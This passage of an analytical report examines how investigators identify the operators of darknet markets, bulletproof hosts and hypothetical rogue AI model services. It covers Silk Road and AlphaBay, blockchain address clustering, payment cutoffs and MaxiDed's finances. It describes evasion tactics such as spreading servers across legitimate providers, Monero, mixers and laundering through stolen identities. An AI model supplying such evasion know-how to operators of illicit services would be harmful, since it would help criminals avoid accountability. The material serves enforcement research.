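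Test purchases are more useful for proving a crime than for finding the person behind it. The Daily Beast's *The Mistake That Brought Down AlphaBay, the Dark Web's Biggest Market* reports that within a year of the market's opening, undercover investigators began buying from it, and that their purchases included heroin, fentanyl, a device for copying bank cards at cash machines and 46 fake driving licences. According to Lawfare, the purchases revealed where several sellers were and supplied most of the material for the indictment of Cazes. They didn't reveal who Cazes was, because buyers on such a market deal with the sellers rather than the operator. A customer of a model service does deal with the operators, but receives only text, so there is no parcel to trace.

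Informants gave investigators access to Silk Road's staff. Lynch describes how agents identified low-level administrators, persuaded them to cooperate and took over their accounts. Special Agent Jared Der-Yeghiayan used one of these accounts, "Cirrus", to talk to Dread Pirate Roberts and enter the staff's private chat. On 1 October 2013, agents watched Ulbricht walk into a San Francisco public library, and minutes later Dread Pirate Roberts came online. Der-Yeghiayan, as Cirrus, asked him to look at messages that users had flagged, which required him to log in to the market. Once he logged in, agents arrested Ulbricht and seized his laptop with the chat still open. The laptop also held a journal, thousands of pages of chat logs and the private key with which Dread Pirate Roberts signed his posts.

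Two of the agents with undercover access also used it to commit crimes, and both went to prison. Shaun Bridges of the Secret Service used a cooperating administrator's account to steal $350,000 in bitcoin from users, according to the criminal complaint. Carl Force of the Drug Enforcement Administration sold Dread Pirate Roberts information about the investigation, partly through an account his superiors didn't know about. Through another secret account, he demanded $250,000 to keep the operator's identity quiet, but he had the wrong name.

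Investigators need informants who know something about the service, and small services employ few such people. AlphaBay had eight to ten staff. A chatbot that resells another company's model might need only one person to run it, which would leave nobody to recruit.

Wiretaps can supply evidence for years, but investigators need to know which connection to tap. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) studied MaxiDed, a bulletproof host. Investigators had intercepted its administrative server's traffic for more than two years before Dutch and Thai police closed the host in May 2018. The intercepted data matched the records on the seized machines, so the wiretap gave an accurate picture of the business while it was still running. An authority in an uncooperative jurisdiction would presumably not permit a wiretap.

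### Detecting abusive hosts from outside

Investigators may know which company hosts a service but not whether that company is an accomplice that would warn its customer. Researchers have therefore tried to identify abusive hosts from public data.

The first methods scored whole networks. The internet consists of tens of thousands of autonomous systems, networks that each manage their own routes to the others. *Tickets to Hide*, by Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, summarises two of the best-known methods. FIRE, from 2009, combined lists of botnets, phishing pages and websites that infect their visitors, and looked for networks where malicious activity persisted. ASwatch looked at how a network connects to others, because malicious networks tend to change providers often, announce blocks of addresses only briefly and scatter their activity across many small blocks.

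Both methods assume that an abusive host runs its own network. A host can evade them by renting servers from legitimate companies, which mixes its abuse with their ordinary business. If a host has its own network of 250 servers and 200 of them are abusive, the abuse is easy to notice. If it instead rents those 200 servers from 20 companies, ten from each, and each company has 10,000 servers, its abusive servers make up only 0.1% of each company's network. The routing also looks normal because it belongs to the legitimate company.

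Alrwais and colleagues responded by searching for sublet blocks of addresses with a high concentration of abuse, even where the provider's network as a whole looked clean. Providers often sublet a block to a customer and record this in WHOIS, the public register of who holds which addresses. Bijmans and colleagues cite Alrwais and colleagues' finding that, in 2016, 80.3% of the addresses on Spamhaus's blocklist were in sublet blocks rather than managed directly by the provider that held them.

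This approach depends on the provider recording the sublet and on the host renting recognisable blocks. Both conditions were mostly absent with MaxiDed, which had no autonomous system or addresses of its own and let outside merchants offer its customers machines from hundreds of legitimate companies. Noroozian and colleagues found that WHOIS showed no sublet in most cases, so a researcher would have seen individual bad machines at different honest companies, with nothing to connect them.

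Scores can also make a host look worse than it is. Large networks contain more abuse because they contain more machines, and a careless host can look much like a criminal one. Bijmans and colleagues, who had access to a notorious host's internal records, argue that outside data alone is weak support for calling a company bulletproof.

Hosts have often kept operating after being detected. According to Noroozian and colleagues, five of the hosts that Alrwais and colleagues had studied were apparently still in business. The host in *Tickets to Hide* had appeared on lists of the worst offenders since the early 2010s and had its own data centre in the Netherlands. Dutch investigators raided the host in September 2020 and copied its records, but it was still operating in 2025.

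A model service might not appear in this kind of data. FIRE and the sublet-block method both start from lists of addresses that have sent spam, hosted phishing pages or controlled botnets. A machine that only answers customers' questions does none of these things, so its address would probably not be on the lists unless someone had reported it for another reason.

### How long identification took

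Few cases have public dates for both when the service opened and when investigators identified its operator. Eurojust's *Largest illegal trading platform for drugs taken down* (2025) reports only that the drug market Archetyp ran for over five years before police arrested its administrator in June 2025. MaxiDed began allowing abuse in 2011, but the date when investigators identified its owner isn't public. In both cases, the time to arrest is an upper limit on how long it took to identify the operator.

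| Service | Opened | Event that dates the identification | Time since opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | January 2011 | Alford finds Ulbricht's name, early June 2013 | About 2 years 5 months |
| Silk Road | January 2011 | Ulbricht becomes the FBI's lead suspect, by mid-September 2013 | About 2 years 8 months |
| AlphaBay | September 2014 | Police learn of Cazes's email address, December 2016 | About 2 years 3 months |
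| MaxiDed | 2011, as an abusive host | Police arrest the alleged owner, May 2018 | At most about 7 years |
| Archetyp | Around 2020 or earlier | Police arrest the administrator, June 2025 | At most the 5 or more years it ran |

The AlphaBay figure would be two months longer if counted from July 2014, when Cazes created the market, according to the Department of Justice's *Indictment*. These figures measure how long investigators took to get a name, and a prosecutor needs more than that. Cazes was indicted about six months after the police learned of his email address.

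The Storm-2139 case, in which Microsoft named four alleged members of a group reselling its models, seems to have gone faster. Microsoft had the names about seven months after it noticed the abuse, but nobody has published when the group started. Microsoft's task was also much easier because it was investigating traffic on its own computers. If a service ran its own copy of a model, the developer would have no such traffic to study.

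### The operators nobody caught

Silk Road and AlphaBay can't show that operators always make a mistake eventually, because police solved both cases. Suppose there are 100 hidden services, and police identify only operators who once exposed a personal email address. If ten operators made that mistake, police solve ten cases, and if 90 made it, they solve 90. Every solved case contains a mistake either way, so a reader of the court files couldn't tell whether investigators find a tenth of operators or nine tenths.

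The times in the table have the same problem. They exclude any service whose operator was never identified, however long ago it opened, so those cases can't lengthen the average. The figure of two to three years comes from two successful investigations of very large markets, which had attracted far more police attention than a small chatbot would.

Estimating the share of operators found would require a list of all the services that operated in some period, including those whose operators nobody traced. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest substitute is to compare how many services police seized with how many people they arrested. In December 2022, American and British police arrested seven people alongside the seizure of 48 booters' domains, or roughly one arrest for every seven services. In December 2024, police seized 27 booters and arrested three operators, or one arrest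 for every nine services.

These ratios are poor measures of how many operators investigators identified. Police may know the name of someone they can't arrest, or may arrest that person a year later. One person can also run several booters, and the ratios leave out services that investigators never noticed. The ratios do suggest that taking a website offline is considerably easier than arresting the person who runs it.

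Some services also close before anyone identifies their operators. Atlantis, a rival of Silk Road, announced in September 2013 that it was shutting down for "security reasons outside of our control" and gave users a week to withdraw their money. The Register described the closure as unexplained. A market that closes this way counts as neither a success for investigators nor a surviving service, and it leaves no seized server for researchers to study.

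Geography may also bias the record. Ulbricht, Cazes and Archetyp's administrator were arrested in the United States, Thailand and Spain, where the authorities were willing to act. Police usually publish how they identified a suspect when they bring charges, and they have less reason to do so when the suspect is out of reach. Some operators in uncooperative jurisdictions may therefore be missing from the public record even though investigators know who they are.

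## How are payments traced, and what happens when they are cut off?

Every bitcoin payment is on public record, but the record contains no names. Investigators find the names by working out which addresses share an owner, making test payments and asking exchanges for customer details. Cutting off a seller's payments can work without anyone learning who the seller is. After PayPal closed accounts belonging to DDoS-for-hire services in 2015, the share of studied services that were active fell to about a tenth. Several moved to bitcoin and lost many customers.

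### From an address to a name

Computers around the world, rather than a central company, keep copies of Bitcoin's ledger, the blockchain, which anyone can download. Each entry records a transfer from one or more addresses to others. An address is a string of characters that its owner can create without giving a name, and one person can have thousands. *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) describes ownership as anonymous but the flow of money as visible to everyone.

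Researchers can add up the payments a business receives from its payment address alone, as they did for WormGPT, but finding out who owns the address takes more work.

Suppose investigators want to know who runs Ash, the invented model service. They buy a ten-dollar subscription, send the payment to address A, which is listed on the checkout page, and then watch the ledger.

| Address | What the ledger shows | What the investigators conclude |
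|---|---|---|
| A | Receives the test payment | Belongs to Ash |
| B | Pays a bill jointly with A, in one transaction | Same owner as A |
| C | Pays another bill jointly with B, a month later | Same owner as A and B |
| D | Receives a large sum from C | Belongs to an exchange, where the investigators once made a test deposit |
| E | Appears beside C as a payer in a third transaction | Same owner as A, B and C (wrongly) |

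The investigators linked B and C to Ash by grouping addresses that were spent from in the same transaction. Spending from an address requires its secret key, so whoever combined A and B in one transaction presumably had both keys. The later transaction combined B and C, which adds C to the group. The investigators can now add up Ash's income at all three addresses, although they paid only one of them.

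At address D, the investigators need help from an exchange, a company that swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money. Many countries require exchanges to check their customers' identities, so the investigators can use a subpoena or court order to ask whose account received the money. Meiklejohn and colleagues argued that an agency with this power would be well placed to identify who was paying whom, provided the owner of the money wanted to cash out. If the exchange is in an uncooperative jurisdiction, the investigators may learn only the exchange's name.

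The conclusion about E is wrong because E belongs to a stranger. Some bitcoin users combine their payments with other people's in one transaction so that outsiders can't match payers to recipients. The grouping rule then treats all the payers as one person. *Full Bitcoin Blockchain Data Made Easy* (2021) points out that a false link can also merge whole groups that were correct before. If E already belonged to a group of 500 addresses, all 500 now appear to be Ash's. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that such errors can lead to missed or false convictions. Analysts can reduce the risk by filtering out joint transactions before grouping addresses, as *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) did in a study of fraud and sextortion.

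### How reliable is the grouping?

Meiklejohn and colleagues tried the method on the entire ledger as of April 2013. The grouping rule reduced its roughly 12 million addresses to about 5.6 million groups. The researchers also made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services, which let them label 1,070 addresses by hand. By extending those labels to whole groups, they could name more than 1.8 million addresses.

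They needed a second, riskier rule about change to get that far. A bitcoin payment, once received, has to be spent all at once, somewhat like a banknote. Someone who received 10 bitcoin in one payment and owes 3 sends 3 to the seller and the other 7 to a new address of their own. Analysts who can tell which address received the change can add it to the payer's group of addresses.

Early versions of this rule grouped addresses that belonged to different owners. The researchers cut its apparent error rate from 13% to 0.17%, but a small number of false links still joined 1.6 million addresses into a single group that included Silk Road, the exchange Mt. Gox and several unrelated companies. The researchers had to exclude two more patterns and remove other errors by hand before they trusted the result.

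The simpler rule works surprisingly well on its own. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) cites an experiment in which the rule identified more than 69% of the addresses in a type of lightweight wallet. The paper attributes the rule's success mainly to habits that users could avoid, such as reusing addresses.

Police now mostly buy this analysis from specialist companies. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested the market leader, Chainalysis, against the internal records of three illicit services that police had seized. According to the breakdown in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026), Chainalysis had identified about 25% of the addresses for BestMixer (a service for disguising payments), 79% for Hansa (a darknet market) and 95% for Wall Street Market (another darknet market). Fewer than 0.5% of its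 attributions were wrong.

When Chainalysis names the owner of an address, it is probably right, but an address it hasn't named might belong to anyone. Three services are a small sample, and Lubbertsen and colleagues found it difficult to generalise their results to a second tracing company.

### What tracing has found

The Hansa case shows how a payment can lead to a server. Dutch police, who eventually ran the market themselves, were monitoring its server in the Netherlands before it moved to Lithuania. According to Vu and colleagues, the police found it again through a payment from a bitcoin address that appeared in the old server's logs. The money presumably went to the new host or a company that collected payments for it.

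Police traced the Hansa market through its spending rather than its income. Its administrators had changed servers but kept using a payment address that the police already knew. A model service that moves to a new host also has to pay that host, so the same approach could work if investigators already knew an address its operators used.

Data from Hansa later helped to identify an administrator of Wall Street Market. *Argumentation Schemes for Blockchain Deanonymization* (2023) reconstructs the reasoning. The administrator, "TheOne", used the same encryption key as "dudebuy", a Hansa customer who had given the market a bitcoin wallet for refunds. US Postal Service analysts found that money from this wallet had funded two other wallets in the investigation. The money had apparently gone through a commercial mixer, a service that pools many customers' coins and pays out different ones, but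 the analysts reconstructed its path. This gave the police their first lead to TheOne's identity.

Investigators more often trace payments through an exchange. In 2024 the FBI arrested Rui-Siang Lin, the alleged operator of Incognito Market, a drug market with sales of about $100 million. Invezz's *Illicit domains and crypto seized in US takedown of BidenCash darknet marketplace* (2025) reports that investigators combined blockchain analysis with exchanges' customer records.

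In each of these cases, investigators needed a server log, a reused key or a company's files as well as the ledger. Tracing therefore becomes more useful after a first success, because each seized server contains addresses that may reappear elsewhere. Investigators have less to start from when a new service has no connection to earlier cases.

### Cutting off card payments

Private companies can stop card payments, and studies of spam-advertised shops explain why that can hurt sellers. Levchenko and colleagues got transaction details for 76 of their test purchases and found that only 13 banks had processed them. Three of those banks handled payments for almost all the spam-advertised goods. The small number matters because a bank is hard to replace. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, but a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers couldn't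 find a payment company that would provide one in under five days.

The researchers kept buying for another four months. Many of the sellers still used the same bank, and most of those that had switched went to banks already on the list. Only one new bank appeared. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to the banks on such a list, which investigators could update with test purchases faster than sellers could open accounts.

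Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) reported that one bank, DnB Nord, confirmed it had stopped working with the customer concerned soon after the study came out. It also cautioned that closing accounts at three banks wouldn't end spam, since spammers had recovered from large setbacks before and much of their spam didn't sell anything directly.

A follow-up study, *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), tested a more targeted method. The team examined how sellers of counterfeit medicines and software took card payments over two years, and made hundreds of test purchases in that time, according to Krebs on Security (2012). Each purchase revealed which bank had taken the money. Companies whose brands the sellers had copied then complained to Visa, which could warn the seller's bank and threaten it with a fine.

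The contract behind those warnings is particularly relevant to rogue model services. According to Krebs on Security, Visa and Mastercard forbid merchants to sell anything illegal in the buyer's country. A seller in an uncooperative jurisdiction can lose its card payments without breaking any local law, because its bank has promised to follow the rule. Unlike extradition, this measure doesn't depend on the law where the seller lives, only on the card networks' willingness to enforce their contracts.

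Sellers responded by trying to recognise investigators. In the summary of a talk published by USENIX (2016), a computing association, McCoy described payment companies that blocked suspected test purchases while letting real orders through. They used ordinary fraud-detection software and shared blacklists with each other. A failed test purchase doesn't reveal which bank handles the seller's payments, so complaints become slower and more expensive to prepare.

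### PayPal and the attack-for-hire sites

Booters depended on PayPal. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy set out to measure and undermine that business. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Following the Money Hobbled vDOS Attack-for-Hire Service* (2017) describes how researchers posed as buyers at nearly two dozen booters to learn which PayPal accounts the services used. PayPal then began seizing the accounts and the money in them. Vu and colleagues date this to 2017, but Krebs on Security had already reported it in August 2015.

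Within a day or two, the share of booters that were active fell from 70–80% to around 50%, and eventually to a low of about 10%. The sites opened new PayPal accounts, which lasted about three and a half days on average. Some went out of business. More than half a dozen switched to bitcoin, which the researchers found dramatically reduced their number of active customers.

PYMNTS reports that vDOS, a booter with thousands of subscribers, saw its income from PayPal and bitcoin peak at over $42,000 in the month before PayPal began closing its accounts. In its last full month of revenue, it made just over $20,000. Customers who left vDOS may have gone to competitors, so the figures don't show how many attacks the closures prevented.

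The move to bitcoin also made payments harder for the authorities to stop. PayPal knew which accounts it had opened and could freeze them within days. Nobody can close a bitcoin address, although its transactions are public, and the money can be frozen or seized again when the owner sends it to a company. Cutting off PayPal therefore drove away some of the booters' customers but also removed the easiest place to stop the remaining payments.

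### Processors, launderers and Monero

Many services that take cryptocurrency now receive it through a payment company. Krebs on Security's *How Cryptocurrency Turns to Cash in Russian Banks* (2024) reports that Richard Sanders, a blockchain analyst, signed up for 122 cybercrime services, including bulletproof hosts, and found that all of them took payments through Cryptomus, a processor registered in Canada. This suggests that sellers who take cryptocurrency can depend on one company, much as the spam shops depended on three banks. The figure doesn't measure market share, because Sanders may have chosen services that used Cryptomus.

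A payment processor makes tracing harder in one respect. Cryptomus creates a new wallet for every order and later combines the money, so investigators who apply the grouping rule identify Cryptomus, rather than the seller, as the wallets' owner. They then have to ask Cryptomus who the seller was.

In October 2025 Canada's anti-money-laundering agency fined the company behind Cryptomus C$177 million (US$126 million), the agency's largest penalty ever, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Firm Cryptomus Fined Record $126 Million by Canada Agency* (2025). The agency found that the company had failed to report suspicious transactions. Sanders told Krebs on Security (2025) that the fine would just be "the cost of doing business" and asked why nobody had sanctioned or prosecuted the company.

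Sanders had already seen smaller exchanges respond to one attempt to cut off payments by switching suppliers. Binance and other large exchanges stopped serving many Russian banks in August 2023. By September, the smaller exchanges he was following, which turn cryptocurrency into cash at Russian banks, had moved to Cryptomus.

Criminals can pay a laundering service to break the trail completely, but these services don't always work. When Meiklejohn and colleagues tried four early ones, one stole their money and another twice sent back their own coins, possibly because they were its only customer.

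AudiA6 was much larger and better organised. It is suspected of laundering more than €336 million between 2022 and 2025, according to *Ransomware gangs cut off from EUR 336 million 'AudiA6' crypto laundering pipeline*, a Europol statement republished by the American agency FDIC OIG. Customers sent in stolen cryptocurrency and got other funds back within about an hour, minus a 3–10% commission. The operators moved the money through thousands of exchange accounts they had opened with stolen or purchased identities.

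Those accounts undermine the last step of tracing, because an exchange that receives a subpoena may hand over the name and identity document of a real person who has nothing to do with the money. Investigators found more than 6,000 such identity records.

On 10 June 2026 police arrested two alleged AudiA6 administrators in Georgia, took down 25 domains and seized more than 30 servers. They had found some of the people involved by examining devices that Polish police took from an earlier suspect in September 2025. They froze €692,000 in cryptocurrency and seized another €86,000, together about 0.2% of the sum that AudiA6 allegedly laundered. Most of that sum had presumably gone back to customers long before, but commissions of 3–10% would have earned the operators €10–34 million, so the police probably recovered little of their cryptocurrency profits. They also seized more than 80 vehicles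 and several properties.

Monero, another cryptocurrency, is designed to hide much of what bitcoin reveals. Its ledger is also public, but Monero sends each payment to a one-time address, encrypts the amount, and hides the coins being spent among other people's. An investigator who made a test payment to Ash in Monero couldn't watch the money move on to B and C, and couldn't apply the grouping rule.

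Authorities can still identify Monero users from evidence outside the ledger. Invezz reports that the US Treasury blacklisted five Monero and 44 bitcoin addresses that it linked to one operator. Officials can get such an address from a seized computer, a message or a payment page, so the blacklisting doesn't show that they can trace Monero payments. An exchange would also find the blacklist hard to enforce, because it can't see whether incoming Monero came from a listed address.

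Monero is easiest to trace when someone converts it into something else. If a service swaps two bitcoin for Monero and an account at an exchange receives Monero of nearly the same value 20 minutes later, investigators have reason to request that customer's records. Such a match is a lead rather than proof, and it is weaker when many customers make similar swaps.

### How much cryptocurrency reaches bulletproof hosts?

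The most recent estimates come from TRM Labs, a company that sells tracing services. The FBI seized the domain of the bulletproof host Virtualine in October 2026. According to *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026), TRM found that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the illicit money going to the bulletproof hosts it tracks that year. This was the largest share of any host, although Virtualine wasn't among the largest by total income.

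A Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments that the host Virtualine received from senders TRM could identify. A sextortion scheme accounted for almost 17%, a mixer almost 13% and ransomware nearly 5%. If these figures are right, Virtualine depended heavily on one customer, and closing that market would have hurt the host considerably.

Tracing companies have a commercial interest in showing that tracing works and that the problem is large. But they also have reason to avoid false accusations, because police use their results in court. Marrinan argues that this caution makes their totals a minimum, and the missing 75% of BestMixer's addresses suggests the same.

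However, a minimum for the total doesn't give a minimum for a share. Suppose one host received $1 million and TRM could see 90% of it, while all the other hosts received $10 million and TRM could see 36%. TRM would count $0.9 million for the first host and $3.6 million for the others, so the first host's share would appear to be 20% when it was actually about 9%. Virtualine's lead could therefore partly reflect how well TRM knew its addresses.

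The data may be more useful for following one host over time. Seizing a domain doesn't change its owner's bitcoin addresses, so analysts can check whether customers keep paying. That would let them measure the host's recovery without finding its new website.

### Which payments could expose a model service?

A model service's exposure depends on how it gets its answers and whether it charges for them.

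| Type of service | Money it receives | Money it must pay | Who could trace or stop payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller with paid accounts | Subscriptions | Model company, web host, domain | Payment processor, exchange, model company |
| Reseller with stolen keys | Subscriptions | Web host, domain | Payment processor, exchange |
| Rented machines | Subscriptions | Rent for AI chips, web host, domain | Payment processor, exchange, machine owner |
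| Owned hardware | Subscriptions | Chips at the start, then electricity, premises and connection | Payment processor, exchange, chip seller |
| Any type that charges nothing | None, or donations | As above | Only companies that the operators pay |

A reseller that pays for its accounts has to send money to a legitimate company. In Kriminal.ai's case, investigators may learn more about the operators from the model suppliers' billing records than from the bitcoin ledger, unless the operators pay with somebody else's card. A reseller like Storm-2139, which used stolen keys, leaves no such record because the victims receive the bill.

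A service on rented machines has much larger bills. Renting eight AI chips at $2 an hour each, for example, would cost $11,520 for a 30-day month of continuous use, whereas Levchenko and colleagues saw bulletproof hosting for as little as $30 a month. Large, regular payments give investigators more to look for and make the business fragile. With 2,000 customers paying $10 a month, the service would earn $20,000 and cover its rent. If it lost half its income, as vDOS did, the remaining $10,000 would not cover the rent, while a booter with small costs could survive the same loss.

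A service that owns its hardware makes its largest payment before it opens, when it buys the chips. After that, the operators can pay for electricity and premises in local currency through local banks. In an uncooperative jurisdiction, foreign investigators probably couldn't see or stop those payments. They could still try to cut off the income of a service that sells to foreigners, because its customers need some way to pay.

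If a service charges nothing, investigators can't make a test payment to identify its payment address, and PayPal or Visa has no income to cut off. A service that asks for donations is an exception, because it has to publish an address or an account. Otherwise, investigators can trace only outgoing payments, and they need a lead from another source, such as a supplier's records or a seized log like the one that led police to Hansa's second server. If a government or a wealthy supporter pays for the hardware and electricity inside an uncooperative country, investigators may not be able to trace the outgoing payments either.

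## How are bulletproof hosts built, and where are they weak?

Bulletproof hosts once ran mainly on their own networks. Most of those that Spamhaus tracks now rent their servers, addresses and connections from other companies, and one large host, MaxiDed, left most of the renting to outside merchants. A host built this way can replace almost any supplier that drops it. But records that police seized from two hosts point to weaknesses. MaxiDed earned so little that a modest rise in its costs might have made it unprofitable. The other, a Dutch host, ignored most complaints but responded when the complainant could block its customers' email or threaten its connection.

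### Three ways to build a host

In the oldest form of bulletproof hosting, one company owns everything from the building to the virtual machines it rents out. Arnold notes that some of these hosts connect directly to several of the largest carriers, so losing one connection doesn't take them offline. But their abusive traffic comes from a fixed set of addresses, so other networks can easily block all of it at once. The data centre has also become a liability, because a host can't move it quickly when the police investigate.

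The second form is a reseller. Many hosting companies offer bulk discounts to small businesses that sublet the servers. In *Under the Shadow of Sunshine*, Alrwais, Liao and colleagues tested how carefully two such companies check applicants. The researchers applied under a false name and address, with a working phone number. One company confirmed the number by text message. The other phoned, but the call was mostly a sales pitch. Within days the researchers had a server from each, for $79 and $215 a month.

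A bulletproof host that rents space in another company's network can move its customers elsewhere when that company objects. In July 2016, Alrwais and colleagues looked up about 30,000 blocklisted addresses and found only 50 in networks with a bad enough reputation to count as bulletproof. The rest were in legitimate companies' networks.

Some hosts now split the business among many companies. Arnold describes a defunct host in the Netherlands that operated through a disposable American shell company with anonymous directors, leased IP addresses from several brokers and kept its servers in somebody else's data centre. When someone complains about such a host, the data centre may say that its customer is responsible, and the customer may say that he only looks after the hardware. Spamhaus also knows of cases in which a supplier told the people running the host about a police request.

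MaxiDed took the third form, a marketplace. Its merchants had to find the servers and deal with any supplier that objected to the abuse, while MaxiDed found the customers and handled their payments.

Silent Push, a security company, says most bulletproof hosts operate their own autonomous systems, which seems to contradict Spamhaus. The disagreement may be mostly about definitions. CISA says a host can get a new autonomous system number in two to five business days, so having one doesn't mean it owns a building or even a server. Silent Push also finds hosts partly by watching these numbers, so it could easily miss a host like MaxiDed, which had none.

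### Inside MaxiDed

The seized MaxiDed records that Noroozian and colleagues studied run from January 2011 to May 2018. The company was registered in Dominica and openly advertised which kinds of abuse it allowed. Merchants chose from a list of 12, ranging from sharing pirated files to forging the sender's address on internet traffic, a technique used in DDoS attacks. Staff also offered servers for controlling botnets, but only in private chats.

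Fourteen outside merchants listed servers on MaxiDed, and the servers that customers bought came from 394 upstream providers. Many merchants copied offers from the providers' auction sites and bought a server only after a customer had paid for it. Customers didn't know the merchants existed. MaxiDed kept 20% of each sale and passed the rest to the merchant.

The prices were surprisingly ordinary. The median physical server cost $146 a month if the merchant allowed abuse and $95 if not, a markup of 54%. For virtual servers, the prices were $35 and $25, a markup of 40%. Only the riskiest activities cost much more. Across both kinds of server, the median price was $174 where the merchant allowed forged addresses and $50 where the merchant allowed no abuse.

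MaxiDed could charge so little because it provided hardly any protection. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the upstream provider cut them off. One customer whose server went down after complaints had to pay a $300 "abuse fee" to get it back. Customers limited their risk by renting riskier servers for shorter periods, typically 31 days for servers that allowed forged addresses and about 90 for those that allowed only file sharing and similar uses. Despite the lack of protection, no more than 23% of the servers in any risk group were cut off early by upstream providers. Noroozian and colleagues consider "bulletproof" a misleading word for this business because it sold cheap servers that customers could afford to lose.

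### Where could MaxiDed have been stopped?

Targeting the upstream providers that MaxiDed's merchants used most would probably have achieved little, because the merchants could have moved to hundreds of others. Fifteen providers hosted half of the abuse-permitting servers that MaxiDed sold, and 57 hosted 80%. But there is little sign that the merchants needed those 15 in particular, since the two leading merchants had only five of them in common.

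Those two merchants were more important because they listed 89% of the abuse-permitting servers and made 70% of the sales. MaxiDed would have lost most of this trade, at least for a while, if both had been removed. But an outsider couldn't have known who they were, or even that they existed. Closing MaxiDed probably didn't stop them, because they could offer the same servers on another marketplace. A shortage of servers was also unlikely, since customers bought only about a fifth of the 14,931 abuse-permitting offers.

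Payments were a weak point for MaxiDed in its early years, when most of its money came through WebMoney, an online payment service. In total, it received $1.49 million through WebMoney and $1.32 million in bitcoin. MaxiDed found PayPal much harder to use from 2015, and it added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. An action against WebMoney would therefore have done much more damage in 2012 than in 2018.

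Blocklists caught little of the abuse. In 2017, MaxiDed's customers used 906 addresses and 3,573 domain names. The most productive blocklist that Noroozian and colleagues checked for that year flagged 40 of the addresses and 696 of the domain names. The researchers examined MaxiDed's 6,782 paying customers but didn't identify a group whose loss would have closed the business.

That left the platform itself. Police did close it, but such operations are rare and hard to repeat.

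### Why thin profits matter

MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over more than seven years. It paid $1.59 million to merchants and $1.53 million to upstream providers for servers that it listed itself and that almost never allowed abuse. That left $280,618, from which it still had to pay for staff, offices and equipment. Noroozian and colleagues had no figures for those costs, which lowered the profit, possibly to nothing.

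MaxiDed made little profit partly because its administrators also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that carried child sexual abuse material and rented servers through MaxiDed without paying. DepFile's debt reached $399,123. If it had paid, MaxiDed would have had about $680,000 left, still less than $100,000 a year before staff costs.

A 9% rise in payments to suppliers would have wiped out the recorded profit. If DepFile had paid its debt, wiping out the profit would have taken a rise of about 22%.

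Suppose a customer pays the median price of $146 a month for a server. MaxiDed keeps $29 and the merchant gets $117. If the merchant rents the server from a legitimate company for $95, he earns $22. If stricter checks force him to spend another $25 a month on false documents and replacement accounts, he loses $3 a month on every server unless customers will pay more.

It's uncertain whether they would. Merchants had many unsold servers, which suggests that they couldn't easily raise their prices. But customers who wanted to forge addresses already paid far more than those who wanted to share files, so some would presumably accept another increase. Higher costs would probably drive out the least profitable kinds of abuse first, and these aren't necessarily the least harmful.

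Several measures could raise a bulletproof host's costs without anyone having to identify the host. CISA recommends that internet providers ask new customers for proof of identity and bank details, which they can check with a one-cent payment. It also suggests having customers send the provider a code, since bulletproof hosts often use phone numbers and email addresses that can only receive messages. The text message in the experiment by Alrwais and colleagues would not meet that standard. Noroozian and colleagues add that a credible threat of prosecution, even if no prosecution followed, would make a host spend more on secrecy, whereas MaxiDed had been able to advertise on the open web.

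Low profits are a weakness only if the operators need the business to make money. MaxiDed's payments to suppliers exceeded its income from the start of 2017, yet it kept operating until the police closed it. DepFile made $4.4 million between 2013 and 2018, more than 15 times MaxiDed's profit, so the owners may have valued MaxiDed mainly as a source of cheap servers. A government that sponsored a rogue model service might also accept losses.

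### Which complaints a Dutch host passed on

MaxiDed's records show who supplied the servers, but the study of them didn't examine how staff handled complaints. *Tickets to Hide*, by Bijmans and colleagues, examines this at the Dutch host that survived a raid in 2020. It analyzes 1,309,540 abuse reports the host received between August 2011 and September 2020, and 9,227 notifications the host sent to customers.

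The researchers could link only 2.6% of the reports to a notification, or 9.7% excluding copyright and trademark complaints, even though one notification could cover many reports. A notification meant only that the host had told the customer about a problem. The researchers found only four customers whom the host dropped over abuse, all for DDoS attacks. One reseller kept its account despite drawing more than 18,000 reports.

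| Subject of the report | Reports | Share that led to a notification |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual abuse or other harmful content | 9,247 | 45.6% |
| Spam | 40,118 | 19.0% |
| Botnet control or DDoS attacks | 9,480 | 11.1% |
| Malware, phishing or password guessing | 146,572 | 8.6% |
| Port scanning (probing computers for openings) or comment spam | 68,546 | 3.9% |
| Copyright or trademarks | 1,000,730 | 0.4% |

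The identity of the complainant seems to have influenced this order more than the seriousness of the abuse. Industry guidelines treat botnets and malware as more urgent than spam, but the host passed on a larger share of the spam reports.

| Complainant | Subject | Share that led to a notification |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the host's own takedown website | Child sexual abuse material | 94% |
| Spamhaus | Botnet control | 84% |
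| Spamhaus | Port scanning or comment spam | 83% |
| Netcraft, a takedown company | Phishing | 72% |
| Spamhaus | Spam | 60% |
| PhishLabs, a takedown company | Phishing | 54% |
| Dutch hotline | Child sexual abuse material | 24% |
| British hotline | Child sexual abuse material | 16% |
| NetResult, a copyright enforcement company | Copyright | 0.3% |
| An operator of decoy servers | Comment spam | None of 30,467 |

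Spamhaus could hurt the host's whole business. It first lists the address that sent the spam, and many mail systems then refuse messages from that address. If the host does nothing, Spamhaus can extend the listing to neighbouring addresses and eventually to the entire network. This happened in 2011, and the host complained to the customer responsible: "This affects our whole network, thousands of people can't email because of you."

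Suppose a host has 1,000 customers who each pay $50 a month. If a stranger complains about one of them, the host could lose $50 a month by acting on the complaint and would probably lose nothing by ignoring it. If Spamhaus threatens to list the whole network, ignoring the threat puts $50,000 a month at risk. A host that cares only about money will treat the two complaints differently, even if they describe the same server.

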